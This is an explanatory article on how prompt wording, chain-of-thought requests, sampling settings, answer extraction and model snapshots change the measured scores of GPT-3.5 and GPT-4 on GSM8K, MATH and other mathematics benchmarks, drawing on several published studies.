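# How prompts, sampling settings and model versions change the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mathematics benchmarks

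## The models, the benchmarks and the steps of a test run

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are language models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To measure how well a model does mathematics, researchers give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with known answers. They report its accuracy, the share of problems for which its final answer is correct.

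A model's accuracy depends on how researchers run the test as well as on what the model can do. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scores 92.0% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and GPT-3.5 scores 57.1%. Both models saw five solved examples before each problem. OpenAI also prompted GPT-4 to write out its working, while the entry for GPT-3.5 mentions only the five examples. OpenAI had also included some of the benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's training data. The gap of almost 35 points may therefore be partly due to the prompt and the training data, as well as the change of model.

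### What the names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cover

GPT-3.5 came out in November 2022 and became the basis of the free version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat application, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Resurrects Cheaper, Faster GPT-3.5 Turbo*. On 1 March 2023 OpenAI began offering the model behind ChatGPT to developers as gpt-3.5-turbo, through an application programming interface (API) that lets a researcher's own program send thousands of prompts and collect the answers. OpenAI called this service the ChatGPT API until April 2024, according to a note added to its *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. In a 2023 paper, "ChatGPT" may therefore refer to the chat application or to gpt-3.5-turbo. "GPT-3.5" can also refer to an older model that continued a text instead of holding a chat, such as text-davinci-003.

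GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a tracker maintained by volunteers. OpenAI did not open GPT-4 to all paying API customers until July 2023 (OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*). It intended GPT-4 Turbo to be "a cheaper, better version of GPT-4" (OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo*).

The name GPT-4 also covers a base model, which OpenAI first trained only to predict text and then trained further on human feedback to make the chat model. The 92.0% on GSM8K is the base model's score, whereas OpenAI used the chat model for the exams designed for people. The two models score almost the same on average over the multiple-choice parts of those exams (73.7% and 74.0%), but they differ more on individual mathematics tests. The base model scored higher on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admission test (91.4%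 to 86.2%), and lower on the AMC 12, a school competition (20.0% to 32.0%). The AMC 12 has only 25 questions, so the 12-point difference is three questions.

OpenAI also changed each model after its release and sold the successive versions as snapshots. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model, which developers can choose "so that performance and behavior remain consistent" (OpenAI, *GPT-3.5 Turbo*). The digits at the end of the name are usually the month and day, so gpt-4-0613 is the version of 13 June 2023. According to OpenAI's *Models*, an undated name such as gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to the latest version in February 2024, and each response included the name of the version that had produced it. If a paper gives only the undated name and no test date, readers cannot tell which version it tested.

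The table lists the main snapshots with the shutdown dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Snapshot | Family | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 (text completion) | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 October 2026 |
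| gpt-4-0314 | GPT-4 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | GPT-4 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | GPT-4 Turbo | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | GPT-4 Turbo | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | GPT-4 Turbo | 23 October 2026 |

As of December 2026, all of these dates have passed. endoflife.date records GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo as shut down, and OpenAI no longer lists them among its upcoming shutdowns. Its current models belong to the GPT-6 family. OpenAI sometimes arranges dedicated capacity for a customer who needs a retired model, but most researchers can no longer reproduce the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores.

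### The benchmarks

GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K, comes from the OpenAI paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*. Paid contractors wrote the problems, sometimes starting from suggestions generated by the earlier model GPT-3. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver has to find the total for both months, which is 72.

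Cobbe and colleagues had other contractors re-solve every problem, and fixed or discarded those where the answers disagreed. In a second check, on a smaller subset, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. If the same share of the 1,319 test problems is faulty or ambiguous, about 22 are affected. A model that reasons perfectly could then lose a percentage point or two, and small differences between scores near the top are hard to interpret.

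MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from US school competitions and divided them into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different groups of two he can choose. One group has two yellow marbles and six have two different colours, so the answer is 7.

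Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on the benchmark when it appeared, and the scores ranged from 3.0% to 6.9%. They also gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had one hour and no calculator. A student who did not like mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. With so few people and problems, these results are only a rough guide to human performance.

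Four smaller or older collections also appear in studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

- SVAMP tests whether a model reads the question. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, had found that the best solver of the time could still answer 78% of the problems in one popular collection after they had deleted the question and left only the story. They therefore took 100 simple problems, of the kind that schools teach up to grade four, and wrote variations on them. Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. The original asks how many pens Jack has now (5), and a variation asks the same about Mary (8).
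- MultiArith, which Roy and Roth introduced in 2015, consists of arithmetic word problems that take more than one operation. It is one of the early collections that Cobbe and colleagues considered too small to test the limits of newer models.
- AQuA-RAT has about 100,000 algebra problems with multiple-choice answers, so a model that guesses will sometimes be right. Cobbe and colleagues criticised it because many of its problems follow the same template and because its written solutions had poor quality control.
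- DRAW-1K has about a thousand algebra word problems, which a solver has to turn into one or more linear equations.

### One problem through a test run

Suppose a researcher is measuring the accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 on GSM8K, and the next problem is the one about Natalia's clips. She has already picked a model snapshot and decided whether to use the whole test set or a sample, which costs less but gives a less certain result.

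Next she writes the prompt, the text that the model will continue. A zero-shot prompt contains the problem but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt shows several solved examples first, so she must choose how many to show, which ones, and in what order. OpenAI used five examples for GSM8K. The test suite in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses eight by default for MATH, preceded by a short instruction to find the answer and simplify it. Prompts for the same benchmark can also differ slightly between programs. This suite's prompt has an extra "###" before the first example, which the official MATH code does not produce.

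The prompt can also ask for a direct answer, in this case just "72", or for a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. In a few-shot prompt, the examples usually show which kind is wanted, since a model tends to copy their form. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* has an option that adds worked solutions to the examples. Writing out the steps can make a large difference to accuracy. Before GPT-3.5, Cobbe and colleagues trained a small GPT-3 model on GSM8K, and its accuracy was 20.6% when they trained it with written solutions and 5.2% when they trained it to output the answer alone. The problems and the starting model were the same, but they changed the training and not only the prompt.

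Then the model generates its answer. Suppose it has written "Natalia sold 48/2 =" so far. It assigns a probability to every token it could write next, ideally giving "24" most of the probability. A sampling rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. An early mistake can make everything after it wrong. If the rule picks "25", for example, the next line will probably add 48 and 25. Cobbe and colleagues noted that the models of 2021 could seldom recover from such an error.

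The researcher controls the sampling rule with two settings. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature 0 for their single answers, while OpenAI sampled GPT-4's explanations on multiple-choice exams at temperature 0.3. Some newer models do not let the researcher change these settings. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top-p, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

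The length limit also matters, because a model cut off in the middle of its working never reaches an answer. OpenAI had to rerun two competition exams, the AMC 10 and the AMC 12, after discovering a bug that had cut responses short. Testers also choose whether the model may use tools. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator that filled in the result whenever a model wrote a calculation in a special notation. A score obtained this way does not measure the same skill as one from a model that has to do its own arithmetic.

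Researchers may draw one answer to each problem or several. They usually combine several answers by majority vote, which keeps the most frequent final answer. Cobbe and colleagues also reported a more lenient measure, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This measure shows how many problems the model is able to solve, but a user who does not know the right answer cannot tell which of the 100 attempts to trust.

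A program then has to find the final answer in the model's output. GSM8K's solutions end with "####" and the number, and MATH's put the answer in a box, so a model given such solutions in the prompt will usually follow the same format. Without a format, the researcher needs another rule, such as taking the last number in the text. But if the model ends with "She sold 72 clips in all, 48 in April and 24 in May", that rule extracts 24 and a correct solution counts as an error. OpenAI used two extraction methods in its exams. For most runs it read the chosen letter directly from GPT-4's explanation, and for the others it had the model produce the letter in a separate step. It attributed the difference to mismatched code and believed that the effect was minimal.

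The program then marks the extracted answer. For the clips problem it only has to compare the number with 72, although someone must decide whether "72.0" or "72 clips" will pass. MATH needs more rules because its answers include fractions, polynomials and other expressions. Hendrycks and colleagues ignore spaces, allow a unit to be present or absent, treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accept the factors of a polynomial in any order. On both benchmarks the program checks only the final answer, so a model that reaches 72 by faulty reasoning still gets the mark.

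Finally, the researcher divides the number of correct answers by the number of problems. On the full GSM8K test set, each problem counts for about 0.08 percentage points, and 1,213 correct answers give an accuracy of 92.0%.

To judge whether a score is good, researchers often compare it with a trained baseline, which is a model trained on the benchmark's training problems or similar ones. OpenAI compared GPT-4's GSM8K score with that of a version of Chinchilla, another language model, which had been trained in this way and scored 87.3%. GPT-4's own training data included problems from the training sets of both GSM8K and MATH, so OpenAI advised readers to place its GSM8K score somewhere between a true few-shot result, which relies only on a few examples in the prompt, and the result of full training for the benchmark. Contamination, by contrast, means that a model's training data includes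 test problems or near copies of them. OpenAI searched the training data for short strings of characters from the test problems and reported that the GSM8K test set was not there. This kind of search can miss slightly reworded problems.

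## Asking for written working instead of the answer alone

In 2022, prompting OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for a chain of thought instead of a direct answer tripled its accuracy on GSM8K. A year later, a similar instruction lowered ChatGPT's score on a set of arithmetic problems. One reason is that ChatGPT often wrote out its steps without being asked, so the instruction added little.

### Why written steps help

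Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, discuss a problem in which Tom sails a ship at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 pm and returns at 6 miles per hour. The problem asks how long the return takes. The solution has three steps: the outward journey lasts 3 hours, it covers 3 × 10 = 30 miles, and the return takes 30 / 6 = 5 hours.

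Suppose a model has to answer directly, so the text so far ends with "The answer is" and the next token should be "5". The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it has to work out the time, the distance and the return time in a single pass, without writing down the 3 or the 30. If it cannot, it will still produce some number, and a wrong one may look just as plausible as the right one.

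With a chain of thought, the model first writes that the journey lasts 3 hours, and those words become part of the text it continues. To get the distance, it now only has to multiply 3 by 10, and both numbers are already in the text. It writes 30, then divides 30 by 6. Each new number depends on one simple calculation. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this as iterative computation, in which the network reuses its internal representations from one token to the next.

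The same point can be put in symbols. Let x be the problem, a the answer and r₁, r₂, r₃ the three steps. For a direct answer, everything depends on p(a | x), the probability that the model gives to the right answer straight after the problem. With written steps, the probability of this particular solution is

p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × p(r₃ | x, r₁, r₂) × p(a | x, r₁, r₂, r₃).

Each of these factors can be close to 1 even when p(a | x) is small. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and always copies the result correctly solves a three-step problem about 86% of the time and a ten-step problem about 60% of the time. Written steps therefore help most with problems that take several steps, but long problems remain harder than short ones.

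The steps also have to be correct. A version of Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) correctly found that Tom sailed for 3 hours, but then multiplied by 6 instead of 10 and answered 18. The version with 540 billion parameters solved the problem.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from something other than the content of the steps. They used LaMDA, another Google model, which solved 6.5% of GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with a chain of thought. When they replaced the steps with a row of dots, so that the extra tokens had no content, accuracy was 6.4%. When they put the reasoning after the answer, where it could no longer influence the answer, accuracy was 6.1%. Both results suggest that the model used what it had written. The test with dots is weaker evidence, because there were only as many dots as characters in the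 equation for the problem. A chain of thought in full sentences is usually longer, so it also gave the model more computation.

Writing only an equation before the answer did not help LaMDA on GSM8K either (5.4%). In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote the equation (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which took 25% of the minutes instead of the points. When it wrote its working in sentences, it correctly found that he scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total.

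### The first measurements

To get models to write chains of thought, Wei and colleagues wrote out solutions to eight word problems and placed them before each test problem. For comparison, they used the same kind of prompt with only the answers to the examples, and they used greedy decoding in both cases. On GSM8K, including the written solutions raised the score of text-davinci-002 from 15.6% to 46.9%, that of OpenAI's Codex model code-davinci-002 from 19.7% to 63.1%, and that of the largest PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%.

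A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that a model did not need the examples. They ended the prompt with "Let's think step by step" and let text-davinci-002 continue. They then sent the problem and the reasoning back to the model, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

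A one-sentence request for written working can affect the answer because the model continues whatever text it already has. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, a request to explain the reasoning made ChatGPT begin its reply with "Let's break down the problem step by step:", and next-word prediction then produced the steps.

The table gives text-davinci-002's accuracy in both studies. AddSub is a collection of addition and subtraction problems that take only one or two steps.

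| Benchmark | Examples with answers only (Wei) | Examples with steps (Wei) | No examples, direct answer (Kojima) | No examples, step-by-step sentence (Kojima) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | 83.3% | 81.3% | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| SVAMP | 65.7% | 68.9% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| AQuA-RAT | 24.8% | 35.8% | 22.4% | 33.5% |
| GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| MultiArith | 33.8% | 91.7% | 17.7% | 78.7% |

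In both studies, the gain was largest on MultiArith and GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, and AddSub scores fell slightly, as expected from the explanation above. The steps also mattered more than the examples. Kojima and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 scored 15.6% on GSM8K with eight examples that gave only answers, and 40.7% with the sentence and no examples.

Smaller models did not benefit from writing out their working. An OpenAI model that Wei and colleagues took to have 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and they noticed that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Even with text-davinci-002, using a calculator to redo the sums in the written steps raised accuracy only from 46.9% to 49.6%, so most of the remaining errors were probably in the reasoning rather than the arithmetic.

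The score for direct answers also depended on the wording of the prompt. Kojima and colleagues normally prompted for a direct answer with "The answer (arabic numerals) is". When they shortened this to "The answer is", the direct score on MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 22.7%, while the step-by-step score barely changed (78.7% to 79.3%). The measured gain from step-by-step prompting therefore shrank by more than 4 points.

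### ChatGPT with and without its working

Text-davinci-002 wrote out its steps only when the prompt included examples or an instruction to do so. ChatGPT usually wrote them out by default, so researchers who wanted a direct answer had to tell it to leave out the working.

Shakarian, Koyyalamudi and colleagues (2023), in *An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)*, tested ChatGPT on the 1,000 algebra problems of DRAW-1K. They sent the problems to the chat application through an unofficial program because OpenAI had not yet released an API for ChatGPT. In one run in February 2023, they added an instruction that began "Don't provide any work/explanation or any extra text". In another run that month, they left the instruction out, so ChatGPT was free to show its work.

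| ChatGPT's response | Told to show no work | Free to show work |
|---|---|---|
| All answers right | 134 | 513 |
| Some answers right, but not all | 26 | 287 |
| Answers given, but none right | 830 | 186 |
| "No solution" | 10 | 14 |

Shakarian and colleagues counted the last two rows as failures, which gives failure rates of 84% and 20%. Many of the problems ask for two or more values, and a response with only some of them right did not count as a failure. Counting those responses as failures would raise the rates to 87% and 49% and reduce the difference from 64 points to 38, which is still large.

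The two runs also differed in other ways. The instruction to show no work came with detailed rules about commas, spaces and full stops, which could have affected the answers. Shakarian and colleagues used the paid service, ChatGPT Plus, only for the run with working. They believed that Plus offered faster access to the same model, but they did not test this. In January they had used a shorter instruction to show no work, and ChatGPT got all the answers right on 135 problems, compared with 134 in February. OpenAI had announced an improvement to ChatGPT's mathematics between the January and February runs. Neither the new wording nor the update made a visible difference while ChatGPT had to answer directly.

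Asking for working did not prevent every error. In one problem, a whole number is three times another, and adding 20 to the smaller gives 6 more than the larger. ChatGPT set up the right equations but made an algebra mistake and returned 42 and 14 instead of 21 and 7. Across the 1,000 problems, failures became more common as the number of additions and subtractions grew, with or without working, which fits the idea that each extra step is another chance to go wrong. Shakarian and colleagues mainly compared the two prompts, but they also compared ChatGPT with a solver trained for such problems.

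Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, report what looks like the opposite result. They wrote MATH 401, a set of 401 arithmetic problems unrelated to the MATH benchmark. The problems are expressions such as 78 × 64 or the logarithm of 797, rather than word problems. When each problem followed the single word "Calculate:", gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 got 74% right. With the instruction "Let us solve this equation step by step", its accuracy fell to 66%.

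They found the main explanation by reading the responses. When prompted with "Calculate:", the model already wrote out steps for long expressions and answered easy ones directly. For (88 − 42) × (33 × 41) − (13 − 27), both prompts produced a chain of thought. The response to "Calculate:" reached the correct answer, 62,252, while the other made an error in one multiplication and gave 62,352. The instruction therefore could not add steps to the long expressions, where they were most useful, and adding them to easy expressions could help little.

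This explains why the score did not rise, but not why it fell by 8 points. About half of the fall came from two groups of 25 problems each. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% on expressions with irrational numbers such as π, and from 56% to 28% on logarithms. The scoring program took the last number in a response, ignoring numbers in parentheses. In a related test, Yuan and colleagues suspected that this rule misread the model's explanations of logarithms. Some of the fall may therefore have come from the program picking the wrong number out of a longer response. The researchers used the API's default sampling settings, which leave some randomness in the choice of tokens. The falls on long expressions (68% to 64%) and trigonometry (44% to 40%) each amount to one problem out of 25.

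GPT-4 wrote out its steps more consistently than ChatGPT. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-4 in the chat application in March 2023, with a prompt that called it an accurate calculator and asked for four decimal places. It solved every long expression step by step and got 96% of them right. ChatGPT sometimes answered these expressions directly, and was then very likely to be wrong. Part of GPT-4's lead may therefore have come from writing out its steps more often, rather than from carrying them out more accurately.

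The choice of prompt could also affect which model scored higher. *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (2023) compared ChatGPT with an earlier GPT-3.5 model on six arithmetic datasets. ChatGPT scored higher on five of them without a chain-of-thought prompt and on all six with one.

### Which tasks benefit

By 2024 researchers were using chain-of-thought prompts for many kinds of tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, examined whether this was worthwhile. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers on the same model and dataset, with 1,218 comparisons in total.

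The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues did not consider this difference a success, because a chain of thought takes more computation.

They then tested 14 models themselves on 20 datasets, without examples in the prompt. Asking for written working raised average accuracy on the mathematical datasets from 22.6% to 50.2%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 36.5% to 63.3%. On common-sense questions, the average hardly changed (74.8% to 75.7%). On MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

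The gain in mathematics was more than twice as large in these tests as in the published papers. The models and datasets were different, so the averages are not directly comparable. Sprague and colleagues also checked that when they asked for a direct answer, it came early in the response. If other researchers did not check this, some of their "direct" answers may have contained working, which would make their measured gains too small.

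In a further experiment, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models turn GSM8K problems into short Python programs, then compared ways of getting from the program to the answer. Models that gave the answer directly after writing the program missed most of the benefit of written working. They did much better when they worked through the program step by step, and usually best when a computer ran it. This suggests that written steps mainly help a model carry out calculations and keep track of the results. In 2022, LaMDA had trouble with an earlier stage, turning a story into an equation, so the main obstacle may have changed as models improved.

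### Requested and forced direct answers

All of these studies subtract the accuracy without written steps from the accuracy with them, so the result is only as clear as the condition without steps. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons with direct answers. In 16 of them, the researchers had asked for the answer alone, shown examples with only answers, or simply posed the question, and nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning before the "direct" answer. One of the listed studies, from 2024, concluded that GPT-4 benefited most from prompts for reasoning, but it compared those prompts with the bare question, to which the model could reply freely.

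To find out how much this matters, Ariel and colleagues put every question to each model in three ways:

- **Chain of thought.** The prompt included "Let's think step by step", and the model could write up to 3,072 tokens.
- **Requested direct answer.** The prompt asked for the final answer without any working. The model could still write up to 1,024 tokens, which left plenty of room for reasoning.
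- **Forced direct answer.** The prompt was the same as for the requested answer, but the researchers wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply. The model could then add at most 16 tokens.

They tested 29 models with downloadable weights and up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. They used the full GSM8K test set, the 398 problems with numeric answers in MATH-500 (a selection of 500 MATH problems), and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. They held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, which consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, until the other analyses were complete. Because some HotpotQA answers are long names, they allowed 64 tokens for its forced answers.

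Since small changes to a prompt can alter a score, the researchers averaged each model's results over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. They kept another 24 templates to test decisions based on the first set. They used greedy decoding and switched off any built-in reasoning mode. Their main scoring rule accepted answers only in the required box, while a more lenient rule also accepted correct answers in other formats. They repeated the experiment with six larger models and with Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba.

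When asked for only the answer, the models often wrote out working anyway. On both mathematics benchmarks, an average of 43% of these answers were longer than 16 tokens. On GSM8K the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. Asked to divide 10 by 2/3 and give only the final answer, one Qwen model wrote 84 tokens, starting with the rule for dividing by a fraction. Another language model classified a sample of 2,525 responses to answer-only prompts and found real reasoning in about two thirds of the long ones on the mathematics benchmarks. Most of the other long responses only added text, such as a restatement of the question. The model's classifications matched those of two human raters about as closely as the raters' matched each other.

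Models asked for the answer alone sometimes wrote out their working anyway, and this raised their scores. On MATH-500, these long answers were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models got 17.7% right when forced to give only the answer and 46.9% right with a chain of thought. Stronger wording made long answers less common, but a third of the answers were still long when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances".

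The effect was especially clear in Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500, a chain of thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and by 16.0 points over the forced ones (95% interval 12.5 to 19.5). These gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. Let C be the accuracy with a chain of thought, F the accuracy of forced answers, and w the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as a chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. The accuracy of requested answers is then wC + (1 − w)F, and the gain over them is

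C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F).

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the problems, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. Most of the missing gain was already included in the score for the "direct" answers.

The size of this effect varied from model to model, so it also changed comparisons between them. When Ariel and colleagues switched from requested to forced answers, the model that gained more from a chain of thought changed in 20% of pairs on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Showing the models five examples with only their answers lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.67 points when answers were requested, but raised it by 2.87 points when they were forced. The likely reason is that the examples almost stopped the models from writing out their working, cutting the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%.

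This last result makes the early studies look more reliable than the count of 16 out of 20 might suggest. For their comparison, Wei and colleagues also used examples with only answers, so their direct answers probably contained little hidden working. Kojima and colleagues began the reply with words such as "The answer is" and kept the first number that followed, so the model could gain little from any steps it wrote afterwards. Shakarian and colleagues relied on an instruction alone, but ChatGPT's very low score suggests that it mostly followed it.

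Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply can itself change how the model answers. One Qwen model scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones under the lenient scoring rule, although it rarely wrote out working when asked for the answer alone. The experiment shows how large the problem can be, but it tested no GPT models and only one commercial model, Qwen4-Max, so its results cannot be used to correct published GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores.

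### When reasoning cannot be switched off

A "gain from chain of thought" thus compares a prompt that asks for steps with whatever the model writes under the other prompt. For Qwen4-Max, a user would gain roughly 2.7 points by asking for steps instead of the answer alone. The 16.0-point gain is closer to the value of written reasoning itself, although it also includes any effect of starting the reply and cutting it short. The first figure is more useful for choosing a prompt, and the second for measuring how much a model relies on written steps. A gain measured on one version of a model may not hold for another, as GPT-4 lost its gain on one task between two snapshots.

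Many newer models have a built-in reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Researchers can still measure what this mode adds if they can switch it off, but they face the same choice of comparison. Ariel and colleagues tested eight such models on GSM8K. Average accuracy was 84.6% with the reasoning mode on. With it off, accuracy was 56.6% when the answer was requested and 43.1% when it was forced. The reasoning mode thus added 28.0 percentage points by the first comparison and 41.5 by the second. Some answers in reasoning mode were cut off at the length limit, so both gains may be too low.

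According to Ariel and colleagues, as of November 2026 the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and do not accept requests with reasoning switched off. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt for such a model tests only the effect of more reasoning, so a small gain is weak evidence about whether the model needs its steps. Ariel and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a negligible benefit from chain-of-thought prompts in dedicated reasoning models, as one would expect if the models reasoned in steps with or without the prompt.

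A short reply from one of these models also doesn't prove that the model answered directly, because it may have reasoned before the visible reply. To force a direct answer, researchers need an interface that lets them write the start of the reply, and not every provider offers one. Ariel and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a gain from chain of thought state how they obtained the direct answers and what share of them were long. For a model with a separate reasoning stage, the length of an answer would have to include the reasoning tokens as well as the visible text.

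## Worked examples and wording in the prompt

GPT-4-turbo solved 5 percentage points more of the GSM8K test problems than GPT-4 when the prompt was a short instruction, but GPT-4 scored slightly higher when the prompt included eight worked examples. Zhang, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2024) collected these scores for *Efficient Contextual LLM Cascades through Budget-Constrained Policy Learning*, to train a program that picks a model and a prompt for each problem within a fixed budget. They tried several prompts on each model, so their results show how much the prompt alone can change a score.

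### What examples can supply

For the problem about Natalia's clips, their zero-shot prompt would look roughly like this:

> You are a math solver. Give the answer to the following question. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell in total?

The few-shot prompt puts eight solved problems before the new one. They are the same eight that Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022. In shortened form, the prompt would be:

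> Follow the given examples and answer the question.
>
> Question: A grove has 15 trees. Workers plant some more, and now it has 21. How many did they plant? Let's think step by step. The number rose from 15 to 21, so they planted 21 − 15 = 6. The answer is 6.
>
> (Seven more solved problems follow.)
>
> Question: Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell in total?

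The examples give the model a format for its answer, since each ends with "The answer is" and a number. They also indicate how much working to write, here two or three short sentences. They can show a method too, such as subtracting the earlier number from the later one, but this only helps a model that would not otherwise have used it.

In another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, examples strongly affected how much working GPT-4 wrote. It had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". Without examples, GPT-4 wrote 30 tokens on average and got 81.7% right. With four examples that gave only the answers, it wrote about 6 tokens and got 24.3% right. With the same four names worked out letter by letter, it wrote 63 tokens and got 93.2% right. The answer-only examples were correct, but GPT-4 copied their short format and lost the benefit of writing out the steps.

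### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without examples

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results on the GSM8K test set, all at temperature 0. The lengths are averages in tokens.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Prompt length | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | "Math solver" instruction | 73.62% | 91 | 115 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Eight simple worked examples | 79.15% | 774 | 108 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Harder worked examples | 82.94% | 2,416 | 49 |
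| GPT-4 | "Math solver" instruction | 83.17% | 89 | 82 |
| GPT-4 | Eight simple worked examples | 92.95% | 772 | 104 |
| GPT-4-turbo | "Math solver" instruction | 88.48% | 89 | 167 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Eight simple worked examples | 92.34% | 772 | 150 |

With the instruction alone, GPT-4-turbo solved about 70 more problems than GPT-4. With the simple examples, it solved about 8 fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4-turbo therefore appeared clearly better at school mathematics only under the first prompt.

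Differences in prompts could also hide the difference between two generations of models. GPT-3.5-turbo with the harder examples scored almost the same as GPT-4 with the instruction. If one paper reported the first score and another the second, a reader who ignored the prompts would think that GPT-4 was no better at these problems.

The simple examples raised GPT-4's score by 9.8 points and GPT-4-turbo's by only 3.9. GPT-4 may have gained more because, with the instruction alone, it answered some problems without writing out the steps. The instruction was to "give the answer" and did not mention steps. Without examples, GPT-4 wrote the least of the three models, and it was the only one that wrote more after seeing them.

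A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole gap. Suppose GPT-4 answered 23% of the problems directly, in about 10 tokens each, and got half of those right, while its other answers were as long and as accurate as those it gave after the examples. Its average output would then be 0.77 × 104 + 0.23 × 10 ≈ 82 tokens, and its accuracy would be 0.77 × 93% + 0.23 × 50% ≈ 83%. Both match the table. But the averages would also fit if GPT-4 had written somewhat shorter working for every problem, and we could only tell which happened from the individual responses.

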